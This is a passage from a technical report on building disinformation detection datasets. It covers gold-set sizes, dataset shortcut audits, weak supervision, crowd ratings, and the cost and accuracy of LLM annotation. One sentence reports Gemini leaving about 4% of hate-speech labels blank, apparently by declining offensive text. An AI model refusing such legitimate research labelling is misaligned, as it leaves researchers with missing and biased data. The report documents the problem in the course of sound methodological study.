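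Maarouf and colleagues labelled 1,000 posts on anti-Muslim propaganda in India and 1,000 on propaganda against the Uyghurs, added them to their 30,000 on Ukraine, and trained on the mixture. Their best detector had an F1 of 0.68 on Ukraine, 0.65 on the Uyghurs and 0.54 on India. They consider this high given how few posts they added for each new topic, which seems fair for the Uyghur posts. All the posts were in English, so the result doesn't show whether the method works for new languages.

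Video is expensive to label because someone has to watch it. At €15 an hour, watching a one-minute clip costs 25 cents, several times the price of reading a short comment. Many projects convert video to text. The Bolsonaro study used transcripts, which is sensible for a politician who talks to the camera. Transcripts would not help with an old clip of a flood presented as new, because the deception is in the pictures.

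### What a small test set can measure

Teams with little money tend to economise on the gold set, although it often needs more work per item than the training data. Hakimi and colleagues bought labels for 5,000 comments, 1,200 of them for the gold set. Three or six people judged each gold comment, and one person judged each of the other 3,800. The gold set made up less than a quarter of the comments but took more than half of the judgements, about 4,350 of 8,150.

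The researchers used 15% of the gold set to decide when to stop training, which left 1,020 comments for the final test. About 21.7% of them are hostile, so recall rests on 221 comments. Suppose a detector finds 70% of these. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a proportion gives

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 221) = 0.06

The true recall could therefore easily be between 0.64 and 0.76, so a rival detector with a measured recall of 0.74 might be no better. Halving the error bar takes four times as many comments.

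Hakimi and colleagues had enriched their sample of 1,020 comments with hostile ones, which gave them 221 positive cases. A random sample of the same size from a stream with 1% hostile content would have contained about ten. If a detector found seven of those ten, its measured recall would be 0.70, but its true recall could be anywhere from about 0.40 to 0.89. Getting 221 positive cases by random sampling would take about 22,000 labels for the test set alone.

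The error bar is calculated as if the gold labels were right. An expert relabelled 120 of the gold comments without seeing the crowd's answers and agreed with the majority label on 88.3%. Some of the disagreements will be over comments on which reasonable people differ, and a bigger gold set does not resolve those.

### Labels by publisher or forum

The cheapest way to get more labels is to rate whole news outlets and apply each rating to all of the outlet's articles. *NELA-GT-2018* (2019) contains 713,534 articles collected from 194 outlets over ten months, and combines eight independent assessments of the outlets. *NELA-GT-2022* (2022) contains 1,778,361 articles from 361 outlets, 337 of which have a rating from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses publishers. One rating covers about 5,000 articles on average, so the labelling cost per article is close to zero.

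Fakeddit uses forums in much the same way. It labels posts from a chosen set of Reddit forums according to each forum's theme, a technique called distant supervision. Every post from a forum for sharing doctored photographs, for example, counts as manipulated content. Wang and colleagues object that a forum's theme may not reflect what people discuss there, and that labels from keywords, hashtags or user data similarly oversimplify content.

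The greater danger is that a classifier learns to recognise the outlets instead of disinformation. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examined this in ISOT, a popular collection of 21,417 articles from the news agency Reuters and 23,481 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Detectors routinely score above 0.98 on it. The agency's name appears in brackets in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A program given only the subject headings classified every article correctly, because the two groups use different headings.

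Verma deleted the headings, the agency's name and 6,251 duplicate articles, but the F1 of a simple word-counting classifier fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. Deleting the 1,000 most informative words as well left it at 0.926. The most useful words included "said" and the names of weekdays for Reuters articles, and "video", "featured" and "getty" (from picture credits) for the others. These words reflect how a newsroom writes and publishes, so deleting a short list of them can't remove the problem. Just 543 labelled articles were enough for an F1 of 0.93, which would look to a team with a small budget like a way to detect disinformation with few labels.

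Scores dropped when the subjects changed between training and testing. Verma trained on Reuters' politics coverage and some of the flagged outlets' sections, then tested on Reuters' world news and the outlets' other sections. The best word-counting classifier fell from 0.991 to 0.807. Much of that fall came from a lower share of fake articles in the new test set, and the score was 0.943 after correcting for this. DistilBERT, a larger model, scored 0.689 after the same correction, down from 0.999 on the random split, because it had learned the publishers' habits more thoroughly.

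Verma also tried the detectors on the 1,267 test items of LIAR, a collection of short political statements with PolitiFact's verdicts. All three had an AUC between 0.54 and 0.57. AUC is the probability that a random fake item gets a higher score than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The test is harsh because the statements average about 18 words and the articles over 400. Thibault and colleagues also estimate that more than a quarter of LIAR's claims may be impossible to assess even with a web search, and they found that GPT-4 with a search tool reached an F1 of only 0.45 on it. ISOT's labels probably explain much of the detectors' failure, but not all of it.

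ISOT also complicates the evidence on how detectors age. When Verma trained on its earlier articles and tested on later ones, performance hardly changed. Publishers' styles were stable over the period, so a detector that had learned style kept working. A good result on later data therefore doesn't prove that a detector has learned anything about truth.

### What audits of datasets have found

Problems like ISOT's are common. Thibault and colleagues collected 75 misinformation datasets and checked the 45 that consist of claims or paragraphs, as far as the data allowed. To test for misleading words, they trained a classifier on only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset. Those words aren't enough to judge whether a text is true, so a high score points to a flaw in the data. They flagged twelve datasets, including six of the nine that contain paragraphs.

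A similar test classified items using only their date, or the part of a tweet's ID that encodes the time. On Twitter15 and Twitter16, two standard collections of rumours, time alone gave an F1 above 0.80. Builders often collect true and false items in different periods, so a detector can recognise the period. ISOT also failed this test. That is compatible with Verma's result, because many of ISOT's fake articles date from outside the months that its real ones cover, and Verma's split by date left those out.

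*Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (2022) explains how such cues get into rumour collections. Researchers search for tweets about an event by keyword and obtain many near-identical tweets with the same label. If they split the tweets at random, close copies land in both the training and the test data. The five largest events supply 96% of PHEME, another rumour collection, so a detector can do well there by memorising those events. Thibault and colleagues did not flag PHEME for misleading words, so a test with 40 words may miss cues of this kind.

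Many labels are also unusable as a standard for testing, since a detector can be marked wrong for a defensible answer. The eight experts who found that at least half of the claims need a search also found that, in most of the 29 datasets, more than a quarter of the claims were too vague to check even with a search. Two experts then read GPT-4's explanations in cases where its verdict differed from the label. They agreed that the explanation was valid in 38 of 100 such cases in FEVER and 55 of 100 in LIAR-New, a collection of political claims. One FEVER claim was "Vietnam is a place", and GPT-4's explanation was that Vietnam is a country. Some labels depend on context that the dataset leaves out, such as a fake video that accompanied the claim.

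Several of these checks need no new labels. A team can train on the metadata alone, or on a few hundred items, and treat a high score as suspicious. It can also keep whole topics out of the training data. Thibault and colleagues recommend reading at least 25 items that the detector got right and 25 that it got wrong. They think this reading would have exposed many of the faults they found.

### Combining many rough rules

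A single proxy such as the publisher's reputation has its own consistent errors. Before language models could label posts directly, one solution was to combine many proxies with different errors. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *CoAnnotating*, list rules of thumb, knowledge bases, existing models and third-party tools as sources of such weak labels. Data programming, the method behind the software Snorkel, estimates how reliable each source is without any human labels. It works as follows:

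1. Someone writes short rules. Each one looks at a post and outputs "false", "not false" or nothing. For vaccine posts, rule A might check for a link to an unreliable site, rule B for replies that dispute the post, and rule C for wording from a known false claim.
2. A program applies the rules to thousands of unlabelled posts and counts how often each pair gives the same answer.
3. It estimates each rule's accuracy from those counts.
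4. It combines the answers on each post into a probability that the post is false.
5. A classifier trains on these probabilities in place of labels.

Estimating accuracy without any correct answers sounds impossible, but a case with three rules shows how it works. Assume that every rule always gives an answer, that each is equally accurate on false and other posts, and that they make their mistakes independently. Write a for a rule's accuracy and m for 2a − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect rule. Two rules agree when both are right or both are wrong, and the algebra reduces to a simple relation:

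2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = m₁ × m₂

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of posts, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third leaves m for A squared:

m(A)² = 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64

So m is 0.8 for A, and A's accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C. Snorkel fits a statistical model to all the rules together, but it uses the same information.

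If B and C mark a post as false and A does not, a majority vote would call it false. If false and other posts are equally common, the odds that it is false are (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 1.04, or a probability of 51%. The classifier's penalty for a score p becomes −0.51 ln(p) − 0.49 ln(1 − p), which pushes it towards a score near one half instead of a firm answer. The trained classifier can also handle posts that no rule covers, because it has learned from all the words in the posts, not just those in the rules.

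The rarity of false posts is a problem here too. If only 1% of posts are false, the same three answers imply a probability of about 1%, not 51%. The method needs a realistic estimate of prevalence, and getting one usually takes human labels.

The assumption that rules make mistakes independently is a bigger weakness. If B is a copy of A, perhaps because both draw on the same list of unreliable sites, the two agree on every post, and the formula gives A an accuracy of 100% when its true accuracy is 90%. Engineers can tell the program which rules are related, but only if they notice the connection. Rules for disinformation tend to make the same mistakes, since most check reputation, reactions or wording, and none checks whether the claim is true.

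### Crowd ratings of headlines

Another option is to average quick judgements from many ordinary people. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Jennifer Allen and colleagues tested this on 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans on the platform Mechanical Turk rated the accuracy of the headlines and opening sentences. The average rating of a small group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans matched the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers matched one another.

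Averaging ratings works because individual errors partly cancel. A standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k ratings as kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one rater. Wang and colleagues' crowd workers had an alpha of 0.15 on whether a post was speculation. If we take that as a rough value for r, the reliability is only 0.35 with three raters, 0.64 with ten and 0.84 with thirty. Hakimi and colleagues' judgements cost about five cents each, so ten ratings would cost about 50 cents a post, as much as one FEVER verdict.

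The formula measures how well the crowd would agree with another crowd of the same kind. If most people believe a falsehood, a crowd of thirty will reliably confirm it. Crowd ratings are therefore more useful for claims people can judge by common sense than for technical ones, and for ranking articles for checking than for giving final verdicts.

### HQP: weak labels against human labels

Maarouf and colleagues compared weak and human labels on the same posts. The human labels came from students and graduates on Prolific. The team revised the instructions three times, until agreement in a trial exceeded an alpha of 0.8. Two people then judged each post, in batches of 100 that included ten posts the researchers had already labelled. The team repeated the 7.5% of batches in which a worker got more than two of those ten wrong or the pair's kappa was 0.4 or lower. Kappa for the final collection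 was 0.71.

The weak label came from the search and counted a post as propaganda if it came from the group that users had accused in replies. It matched the human label on 41% of posts. Since only 15.4% of the posts were propaganda, labelling every post as not propaganda would have matched 84.6%. Missed propaganda can account for at most 15.4 points of the 59% that the weak label got wrong, so it must have wrongly marked at least 43% of all posts as propaganda, because people accuse each other of it very freely.

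The researchers then trained the same models on different labels and tested them all on human-labelled posts. These are the results for BERTweet, a language model that had already processed a large number of tweets:

| Training labels | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier dataset, labels by source | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3.2 million posts, labels by accusation | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
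| The HQP posts, labels by accusation | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| The HQP posts, human labels | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

The last two rows have almost the same recall but differ in precision. The detector trained on more than three million weak labels has a precision of 0.16, barely better than the 0.154 that flagging posts at random would give. It does far worse than the detector trained on about 21,000 human labels.

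The two rows for the HQP posts are the fairest comparison, because only the labels differ. The other datasets cover other topics or use other definitions, which would lower their scores on this test regardless of label quality. The HQP comparison tests only one crude rule, and the study did not try combining several better rules, which might have done much better. But it does show that more data cannot make up for labels that are wrong in a consistent direction.

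Maarouf and colleagues also tested a method that needs few human labels. They added an unfinished sentence such as "This is ..." to each post and had a language model predict the missing word, with one word standing for propaganda and another for its absence. A program chose the best sentence and words, and they then trained the model on a small balanced sample. In their best version, which also used labels for the stance of each propaganda post, 512 labelled posts gave an F1 of 0.44 and an AUC of 0.80. As few as 64 outperformed the weak labels.

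The figure of 512 doesn't count the extra labelling needed to find enough propaganda posts. Half of the 512 were propaganda, and finding those 256 would take about 1,700 labels in the enriched collection, where 15.4% of posts are propaganda, or 256,000 in a random sample where 0.1% are.

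## How a language model labels posts and claims, and what it costs

A large language model can label posts without training on labelled examples of the task, because it can follow written instructions. Someone writes a definition of a category, and a short program sends the definition to the model with each post and records the answer.

The model produces its answer by continuing a text. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, compare it to a logistic regression with thousands of features that the model computes internally. At each step it gives every token (a word or part of a word) a score s, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

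P(token) = e^s ÷ (sum of e^s over all tokens)

Suppose that after the instructions and a post, "TRUE" scores 2, "FALSE" scores 1, "UNCLEAR" scores 0 and everything else is negligible. The probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the program draws at random from these, about one run in three gives a label other than "TRUE". A setting called temperature divides the scores before the formula applies. At a temperature of 0.2, "TRUE" gets a probability of 0.99, and at 0 the program always picks the label with the highest score. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024) reviewed twelve earlier studies in *The Effectiveness of LLMs as Annotators*. Two of those studies compared temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0 and found that the lower one made labels more consistent without making them less accurate. A consistent label can still be wrong, because the most likely continuation of a text may not be true.

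### From definition to stored label

The text a model receives is called a prompt. For the vaccine post from the first section, a simple one might read:

> Health misinformation: the post states as fact something about preventing or treating a disease that current medical evidence contradicts. Jokes, questions and personal experiences do not count. Answer with one word: TRUE, FALSE or UNCLEAR. Post: covid vaccines just don't work on children

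This definition doesn't say whether "don't work" means that the vaccines fail to prevent infection or that they fail to prevent serious illness. The evidence on the two differs, so the label will depend on which meaning the labeller assumes.

Some teams add a few labelled examples to the prompt (few-shot prompting). *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), which tested 21 models on Reddit posts about cancer, used up to five examples per class, drawn from a fixed pool of ten posts kept out of the test. The models also had to give reasons for their labels and quote the words that contained the misinformation, which makes wrong labels easier to spot. It is unclear whether examples help. In Pavlovic and Poesio's review, they improved results in one study, worsened them in another, and had mixed effects in the rest.

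A fixed answer format lets a program read thousands of replies. Wang and colleagues gave their models definitions of all five categories at once and asked for True or False on each. When a reply came back in the wrong format, they ran the post again. Even so, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash returned no answer on hate speech for 3,989 posts and on satire for 3,970, each about 4% of the collection. It had no such problem with the other three categories. Models sometimes decline tasks that involve offensive text, which may explain the hate speech gap. These blanks should count as missing data, because storing them as "False" would undercount hate speech.

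The next step is a trial on items that people have already labelled. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, used 250 items for each of 14 tasks from published social science. They read the roughly 50 items on which GPT-4's label differed from the human one, then clarified the prompt. On one task, GPT-4 had marked any speech that mentioned a foreign country as being about immigration, so they added that such a mention was not enough. They advise stopping after one or two rounds, because a prompt tuned further may fit only those 250 items. Revising the prompt usually raised accuracy and F1 a little, but it lowered recall more often than it raised it, which matters to anyone looking for rare posts.

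The program then labels the whole collection. It should save the prompt, the exact model version, the settings and the raw replies, because companies change or withdraw models. Fang and colleagues warn that cloud-hosted models can change without notice. Google withdrew Gemini 1.5 Pro during Wang and colleagues' study, and they used Gemini 2.5 Pro instead.

### How much the wording matters

Landrove, Fernández-Pichel and Losada, in *On the Viability of Exploiting Large Language Models for Misinformation Annotation*, measured how individual parts of a prompt affect a model's agreement with human grades. Human assessors had graded web pages on health questions from 0 to 2 for usefulness to the person searching. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, graded samples of 1,000 of these pages under 32 prompts, one for every combination of five optional parts. Its grades had a kappa of 0.11 with the human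 grades when the prompt included none of the optional parts, and 0.59 when it included all five.

Each part appears in half of the 32 prompts, so its effect can be estimated by averaging the kappas with and without it:

| Optional part of the prompt | Mean kappa without it | Mean kappa with it |
|---|---|---|
| The searcher's full question | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| A description of what a useful page would contain | 0.34 | 0.43 |
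| A role ("You are a misinformation assessor ...") | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| A marker for the end of the page | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| An instruction to be strict | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Adding the question alone raised kappa from 0.11 to 0.45. The gain came more from supplying missing information than from better phrasing, since it is hard to judge whether a page is useful to someone without knowing what they asked. The role helped a little, and the strictness instruction made no difference on average, although the best prompt included it. For credibility grades, kappa never rose above 0.04 with any wording.

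*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 64 versions of a prompt and also found that most parts had small effects. Explicit classification rules raised agreement with people the most, by about 3 percentage points. Standard label wording and giving the model a role each added between 1 and 2 points.

A prompt's wording can change many labels even when its meaning stays the same. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a study of business texts, restructuring a prompt's clauses shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points, while swapping in synonyms shifted them by about 3. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found this instability mainly in interpretive tasks, which include labelling most of the categories in disinformation research. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) attributes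 much of it to prompts that lack clear instructions or a defined list of labels. The first remedy is therefore a prompt that has both. Running two or three paraphrases of it on a few hundred posts then shows how many labels still change.

Changing the definition a language model is given affects its labels more than rewording the same definition does. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, had three models label the same texts under competing published definitions of six concepts, including terrorism, hate speech and fake news. They also paraphrased some definitions without changing the rules. Switching definitions changed between 2.9% and 61.0% of labels, depending on the concept and model, and paraphrasing changed between 1.4% and 22.2%. Switching had the larger effect in every case, so the models were not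 simply ignoring the definitions they were given.

The 61.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 on fake news is misleading. The texts were single-sentence political claims, and some definitions of fake news depend on facts about the outlet that published a story. Under five of the six fake news prompts, Sonnet gave at least 98.8% of the claims the same label. Two prompts that each give nearly every claim one label will disagree on almost no claims or almost all of them, regardless of the claims' content. Researchers can easily catch this by counting how often each label occurs before using the labels. The prompts also allowed the answer "indeterminate" for texts that lack the information a definition requires, so the model didn't have to guess.

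### Text alone or text with evidence

The vaccine prompt above requires a judgement about whether medical evidence contradicts a post, but it includes no evidence, so the model can use only what it learned in training. For five of the six models in Wang and colleagues' study, the training data ended before the first post in the collection, so it could not show whether a story about the 2024 vote count was true. The researchers avoided this problem by labelling kinds of content instead of truth, but their definition of speculation mentions "unverified claims", and a model given only the post can't check whether anyone has verified them.

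Labelling from the text alone suits propaganda techniques, narratives and check-worthiness, which mostly depend on the words. A verdict on truth often needs a search, as Thibault and colleagues' experts found. In labelling with retrieval, the model can look things up before it answers. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test on X, gives an example of the instructions:

1. Find the post, and check the author's profile for signs of parody.
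2. Read the thread and the top replies to see how other people understood the post.
3. Summarise this context in one or two sentences.
4. Search the web and X for sources that confirm or refute the claim, preferring relevant, solid and recent ones.
5. Return an empty result if the evidence is insufficient.

The first two steps help keep the model from labelling satire as a lie. The last one gives it an alternative to guessing. For the vaccine post, the search would target trials and health agencies' summaries, and the label could then include links that a person can check.

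A search may also turn up a published fact-check of the same claim. This helps when the aim is to get correct training labels cheaply, but it invalidates a test of whether a model can reach verdicts without journalists. Such a test needs a search limited to older pages, like AVeriTeC's.

### Voting among several models

Different models make different mistakes, so a vote can cancel some of them. If three models are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

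0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

With five models the figure is 0.942. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the gain in practice is smaller.

Wang and colleagues used a small and a large model from each of three families: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All six labelled every post in the election dataset for conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire. Labour costs limited the human check to 1,000 randomly drawn posts, each judged by three crowd workers. Wang and colleagues then compared all 20 possible trios of models with the workers' majority label and kept the best trio for each category. For conspiracy and hate speech, the best trio had one model from each family. Voting usually improved agreement with the workers, though one small model matched the best trio on speculation, and voting with five models did no better than with three.

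Choosing the best of 20 trios on the same 1,000 posts used for testing makes the winner look better than it is. The risk is greatest for a rare category such as satire, where a few posts can decide which trio wins. Choosing the trio on a separate validation set avoids this but leaves even fewer posts for testing.

A vote also hides how much the models differ. The share of posts labelled as speculation ranged from 32.8% to 58.6%, depending on the model. In the published dataset, 59.62% of posts have at least one harmful label, which the researchers take as a sign that such content is widespread, but that percentage depends heavily on which models voted.

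Models also vote on labels in related tasks. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), describes a project in which three models voted on 48,330 labels for media bias.

### The price of a model label

Companies charge for the tokens that go into a model and, at a higher rate, for the tokens that come out. Retrieval adds a fee for each search:

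cost per item = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price) + (searches × price per search)

Take a prompt with 500 words of instructions and a post of 32 words, the average length in the election dataset. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts one token at roughly 0.75 English words, so the input is about 700 tokens. A one-word answer in a fixed format takes perhaps 10. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same prices for that model. One label from the text alone then costs

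(700 × $8 + 10 × $40) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.006

Now let the model make three searches for each claim, at $10 per 1,000 searches. Assume that each search returns two web pages of 2,500 tokens, which is Anthropic's figure for an average page, and that the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. The input grows to 15,700 tokens, and one label costs

(15,700 × $8 + 1,000 × $40) ÷ 1,000,000 + 3 × $0.01 = $0.196

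This is about 33 times as much. The table gives the same calculation for 1,000 posts and adds two cheaper models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Its middle column covers models that write out their reasoning before a short answer. The reasoning tokens count as output, as Google states in its price list.

| Model, with prices per million tokens in and out | Text alone, one-word answer | Text alone, 500 tokens of reasoning | Three searches per post |
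|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 ($8, $40) | $6.00 | $26.00 | $196 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 ($1, $5) | $0.75 | $3.25 | $51 |
| GPT-6 Luna ($0.10, $0.50) | $0.08 | $0.33 | $32 |

With the cheapest model, the search fee makes up nearly all the cost of labelling with evidence, so switching to a cheaper model saves less than the token prices suggest. The figures for searches could be too low, because a model that searches three times in a row processes the earlier results again at each step. Without a discount for repeated text, that would raise the top figure from $196 to $332. The pipeline that Rothermel and colleagues ran had many more steps and cost 66 cents a claim.

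Even $332 per 1,000 claims is a small fraction of the €8,940 that AVeriTeC's annotators cost for as many. Anthropic and Google also halve their token prices for jobs that can wait. But prices change quickly in both directions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash will cost twice as much from 1 January 2027.

### Earlier comparisons with human labour

The best-known early comparison is by Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), who found, according to Pavlovic and Poesio, that ChatGPT's labels were better than those of crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The tasks included judging a text's relevance, topic and stance, which a reader can usually do from the text alone. The cost ratio is therefore weak evidence of what a language model would save in judging whether claims are true.

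In 2024, Pangakis and Wolken estimated the cost of labelling 1,000 tweets at $15 for GPT-4, $124 for crowd workers and $187 for a trained research assistant. The human figures assume pay of $15 an hour, with three crowd workers each spending ten seconds on a tweet, or one assistant spending 45 seconds. The GPT-4 figure is a generous upper limit that also covers training a small classifier on the labels. Using token counts, they calculated a cost of $8,990 for labelling 6.2 million tweets, or $1.45 per 1,000, with ten tweets sharing the instructions in each request.

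GPT-4 then cost $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, close to what GPT-6.2 Astra costs now. Prices for the strongest models have barely changed, but OpenAI now sells a small model for about a hundredth of GPT-4's input price.

The six models Wang and colleagues used cost between $0.05 and $8.97 per 1,000 posts. All six together cost $11.68 per 1,000 posts, or about $1,140 for the full collection. The researchers put the cost of one crowd worker at about $130 per 1,000 posts, so having three workers label every post would have cost about $38,000.

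None of these comparisons includes the time spent developing the prompt. Fang and colleagues point out that researchers have to learn the tools and experiment, and that manual labelling can still be cheaper for small projects. Two working days of a researcher's time at an assumed $30 an hour cost $480, which would buy about 3,700 single crowd labels at Wang and colleagues' price. A model therefore saves money mainly on large collections, or when a team can reuse the prompt.

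### Models on one's own machines, and posts with images

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained weights, so anyone can download and run the models. A team that does this pays for computing time instead of tokens, keeps the posts on its own machines, and can rerun the same model years later. Mamaev and colleagues ran two such models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, at temperature 0. They used Claude Sonnet 5 through Anthropic's service, which had no temperature control for it, so they repeated the same prompt to measure how much its labels varied. Cheap models can also be good enough. In the election study, a small Llama model that cost 17 cents per 1,000 posts on rented chips agreed with the crowd somewhat better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, the most expensive of the six.

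In *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026) used the open-weight model Qwen3.5 27B to label 26,979 posts from X that combined text and an image. The posts were in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, French, German and Hebrew. Crowd workers for this are hard to find, because the work takes language skills, political context and sometimes knowledge of health or economics. The model handles both images and text and supports over 200 languages. One pass took about 24 hours on a single graphics chip, or roughly three seconds per post. If such a chip rents for $2 an hour, a pass costs $48, or $1.78 per 1,000 posts. The researchers ran three passes to see how stable the labels were.

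The evidence came from Community Notes, the explanations that X users attach to misleading posts, so the model did not need to search the web. This keeps the cost low but limits the method to posts that somebody has already explained. The study is mainly about how a post misleads, not whether it does.

The pipeline divides the job into six steps, each with its own prompt and only the information it needs. In the first step, the model receives only the image and names its type. In the second, it identifies the emotions the author wants to evoke, without the note, because those should come from the post itself. In the third, it receives the note and separates misinformation from advertisements, scams and stolen content. Later steps record the topic, the message and the role of the image. In the last step, the model answers up to three questions in sequence: whether the image plays any part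 in the deception, which broad mechanism it uses, and which variety of that mechanism. For instance, one post warned of a major earthquake in Los Angeles within 70 hours and showed a map. Its mechanism is "slanted" and its variety is scientific errors and conspiracies, because nobody can predict earthquakes that precisely.

To check the mechanism labels, two of the researchers judged 630 English posts, chosen to include every label. Half of the model's labels had been secretly replaced with random ones, to reveal whether the judges were approving labels indiscriminately. They judged 79.3% of the model's own labels correct. The share was above 90% for some types, such as images with something removed, and below 60% for staged images. The sample overrepresents rare labels, so 79.3% is not the accuracy over the whole collection. The check covered only English, so accuracy in the other six languages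 remains untested.

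## How often model labels agree with human judgement

Borenstein and colleagues showed their judges a label and asked whether it was right. Most studies use a stricter test, in which people and models label the same items separately and researchers count how often the labels match. Agreement depends mainly on what the label records. Current models match people about as well as people match one another on features visible in the text. When judging whether a claim is true, they do well with good evidence and unevenly without it. Published agreement on credibility and intent is poor, but those figures come from older models.

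### Features visible in the text

The election study by Wang and colleagues covers five categories that a reader can mostly judge from a post's wording. The table shows the average agreement between two models, the agreement between two crowd workers and, of the posts that a majority of workers had labelled, the share that a vote of three models also found.

| Category | Kappa, two models | Kappa, two workers | Recall of a three-model vote |
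|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Hate speech | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Sensationalism | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Speculation | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Satire | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

The paper's introduction gives higher figures, with recall from 0.68 for satire to 0.90 for speculation. It also gives a mean alpha of 0.70 for models and 0.62 for human workers, but both means cover only the best combinations in each category. For the workers, these are the best of 193 sets of annotations on small batches of posts, and some of those sets will have high agreement by luck. The workers' average alpha was only 0.11 to 0.21 in four of the five categories.

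The models' higher agreement does not make them more accurate, because they learn from much of the same text and can share a mistaken idea of what counts as speculation. Two models had an average kappa of 0.58 with each other on that category, but each model's kappa with the workers' majority was only 0.26 to 0.37.

Recall can also overstate the quality of a model that applies a label to many posts. For speculation, the three-model votes had an average recall of 0.85 and an average kappa of 0.31 with the crowd, which together imply low precision. For example, if the models label 500 of 1,000 posts as speculation and the crowd labels 221, a recall of 0.85 means that they share 188 posts and both leave 467 unlabelled. They therefore agree on 65.5% of posts where chance would give 50%, which is a kappa of 0.31. Precision is 188 ÷ 500, or 0.38. Individual models applied the label to between 33%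 and 59% of posts, and the same calculation gives a precision of 0.28 at 33% and 0.45 at 59%. The crowd therefore disagreed with more than half of the models' speculation labels.

The crowd's labels are a weak standard here because the workers' politics affected them. Workers further to the right chose "hate speech" more often and "speculation" slightly less often. Most of these effects were small, and only 3 of the 34 workers were Republicans, so a few people's habits may explain part of them. But a different group of workers would have given some posts a different majority label, which would have changed the models' scores.

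*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* used more careful readers on a related task. Three doctoral students, 165 crowd workers and 13 models applied the same written rules to 100 texts from each of 14 published political science projects. All but one older model agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. The crowd workers agreed with the students much less often.

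Two features of the design may have helped the models. The students, who wrote the paper, did not discuss difficult cases, although annotation teams normally do so to raise agreement. They also drafted the rules with help from GPT-5.5, whose wording may suit language models. The help from GPT-5.5 probably matters little, because the main findings held for three projects that had their own detailed rules.

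In a study of disinformation narratives, Upravitelev and colleagues had people judge whether each cluster of similar texts expressed a narrative, and whether that narrative was on a prepared list. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B did the same task, each under four personas. On the first question, the majority of the eight model votes had a kappa of 0.53 to 0.64 with the human majority, compared with 0.50 to 0.58 between people. This comparison favours the models because majorities are steadier than individuals.

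The models were much worse at recognising clusters that matched no narrative on the list. In one collection, people marked 76 clusters as belonging to the subject but matching no listed narrative, and all eight model votes agreed with them on only 12. The models found at most 26% of the clusters that people placed outside the subject, no matter how few votes the researchers required. A team that uses models to sort posts into known narratives can expect reasonable results, but it would miss most new narratives.

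### Stance

A stance label records whether a text supports or opposes something, such as a treatment. Stance matters for disinformation because a post can repeat a false claim in order to reject it. Landrove and colleagues had GPT-4o mini grade whether health pages would dissuade a reader from a treatment, leave them neutral or encourage them. The model's best kappa with the human assessors was 0.50 for stance, compared with 0.59 for usefulness.

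That 0.50 is an average over 20 samples of 1,000 pages, with a standard deviation of 0.23, so a team that ran the test once could easily have concluded that the model was nearly useless or excellent. The model also gave the "encourages" grade far more often than people did. One page described crystal healing as promoting health "due to the high levels of vibrational energy" in the stones. The model labelled this as support, while the assessors called it neutral, presumably because they took it as a definition of the practice. Both labels are defensible, and a rule about pages that describe a treatment in its promoters' terms would determine which one to use.

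### Whether a claim is true

In the best-known comparison on social media posts, Wojtczak and colleagues had University of Bristol students and four OpenAI models judge posts from MuMiN, a dataset that derives its labels from fact-checkers' verdicts. GPT-4 Turbo was right on 67.2% of posts and the panel of students on 70.1%. These scores are hard to interpret because the paper describes the sample as 88% misinformation. If so, a program that always answered "misinformation" would have scored 88%.

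The published scores imply a different mix. The precision, recall and accuracy of all four models fit a sample of 61 posts with 44 labelled as misinformation, or 72%. The constant answer beats both the model and the students on that mix too:

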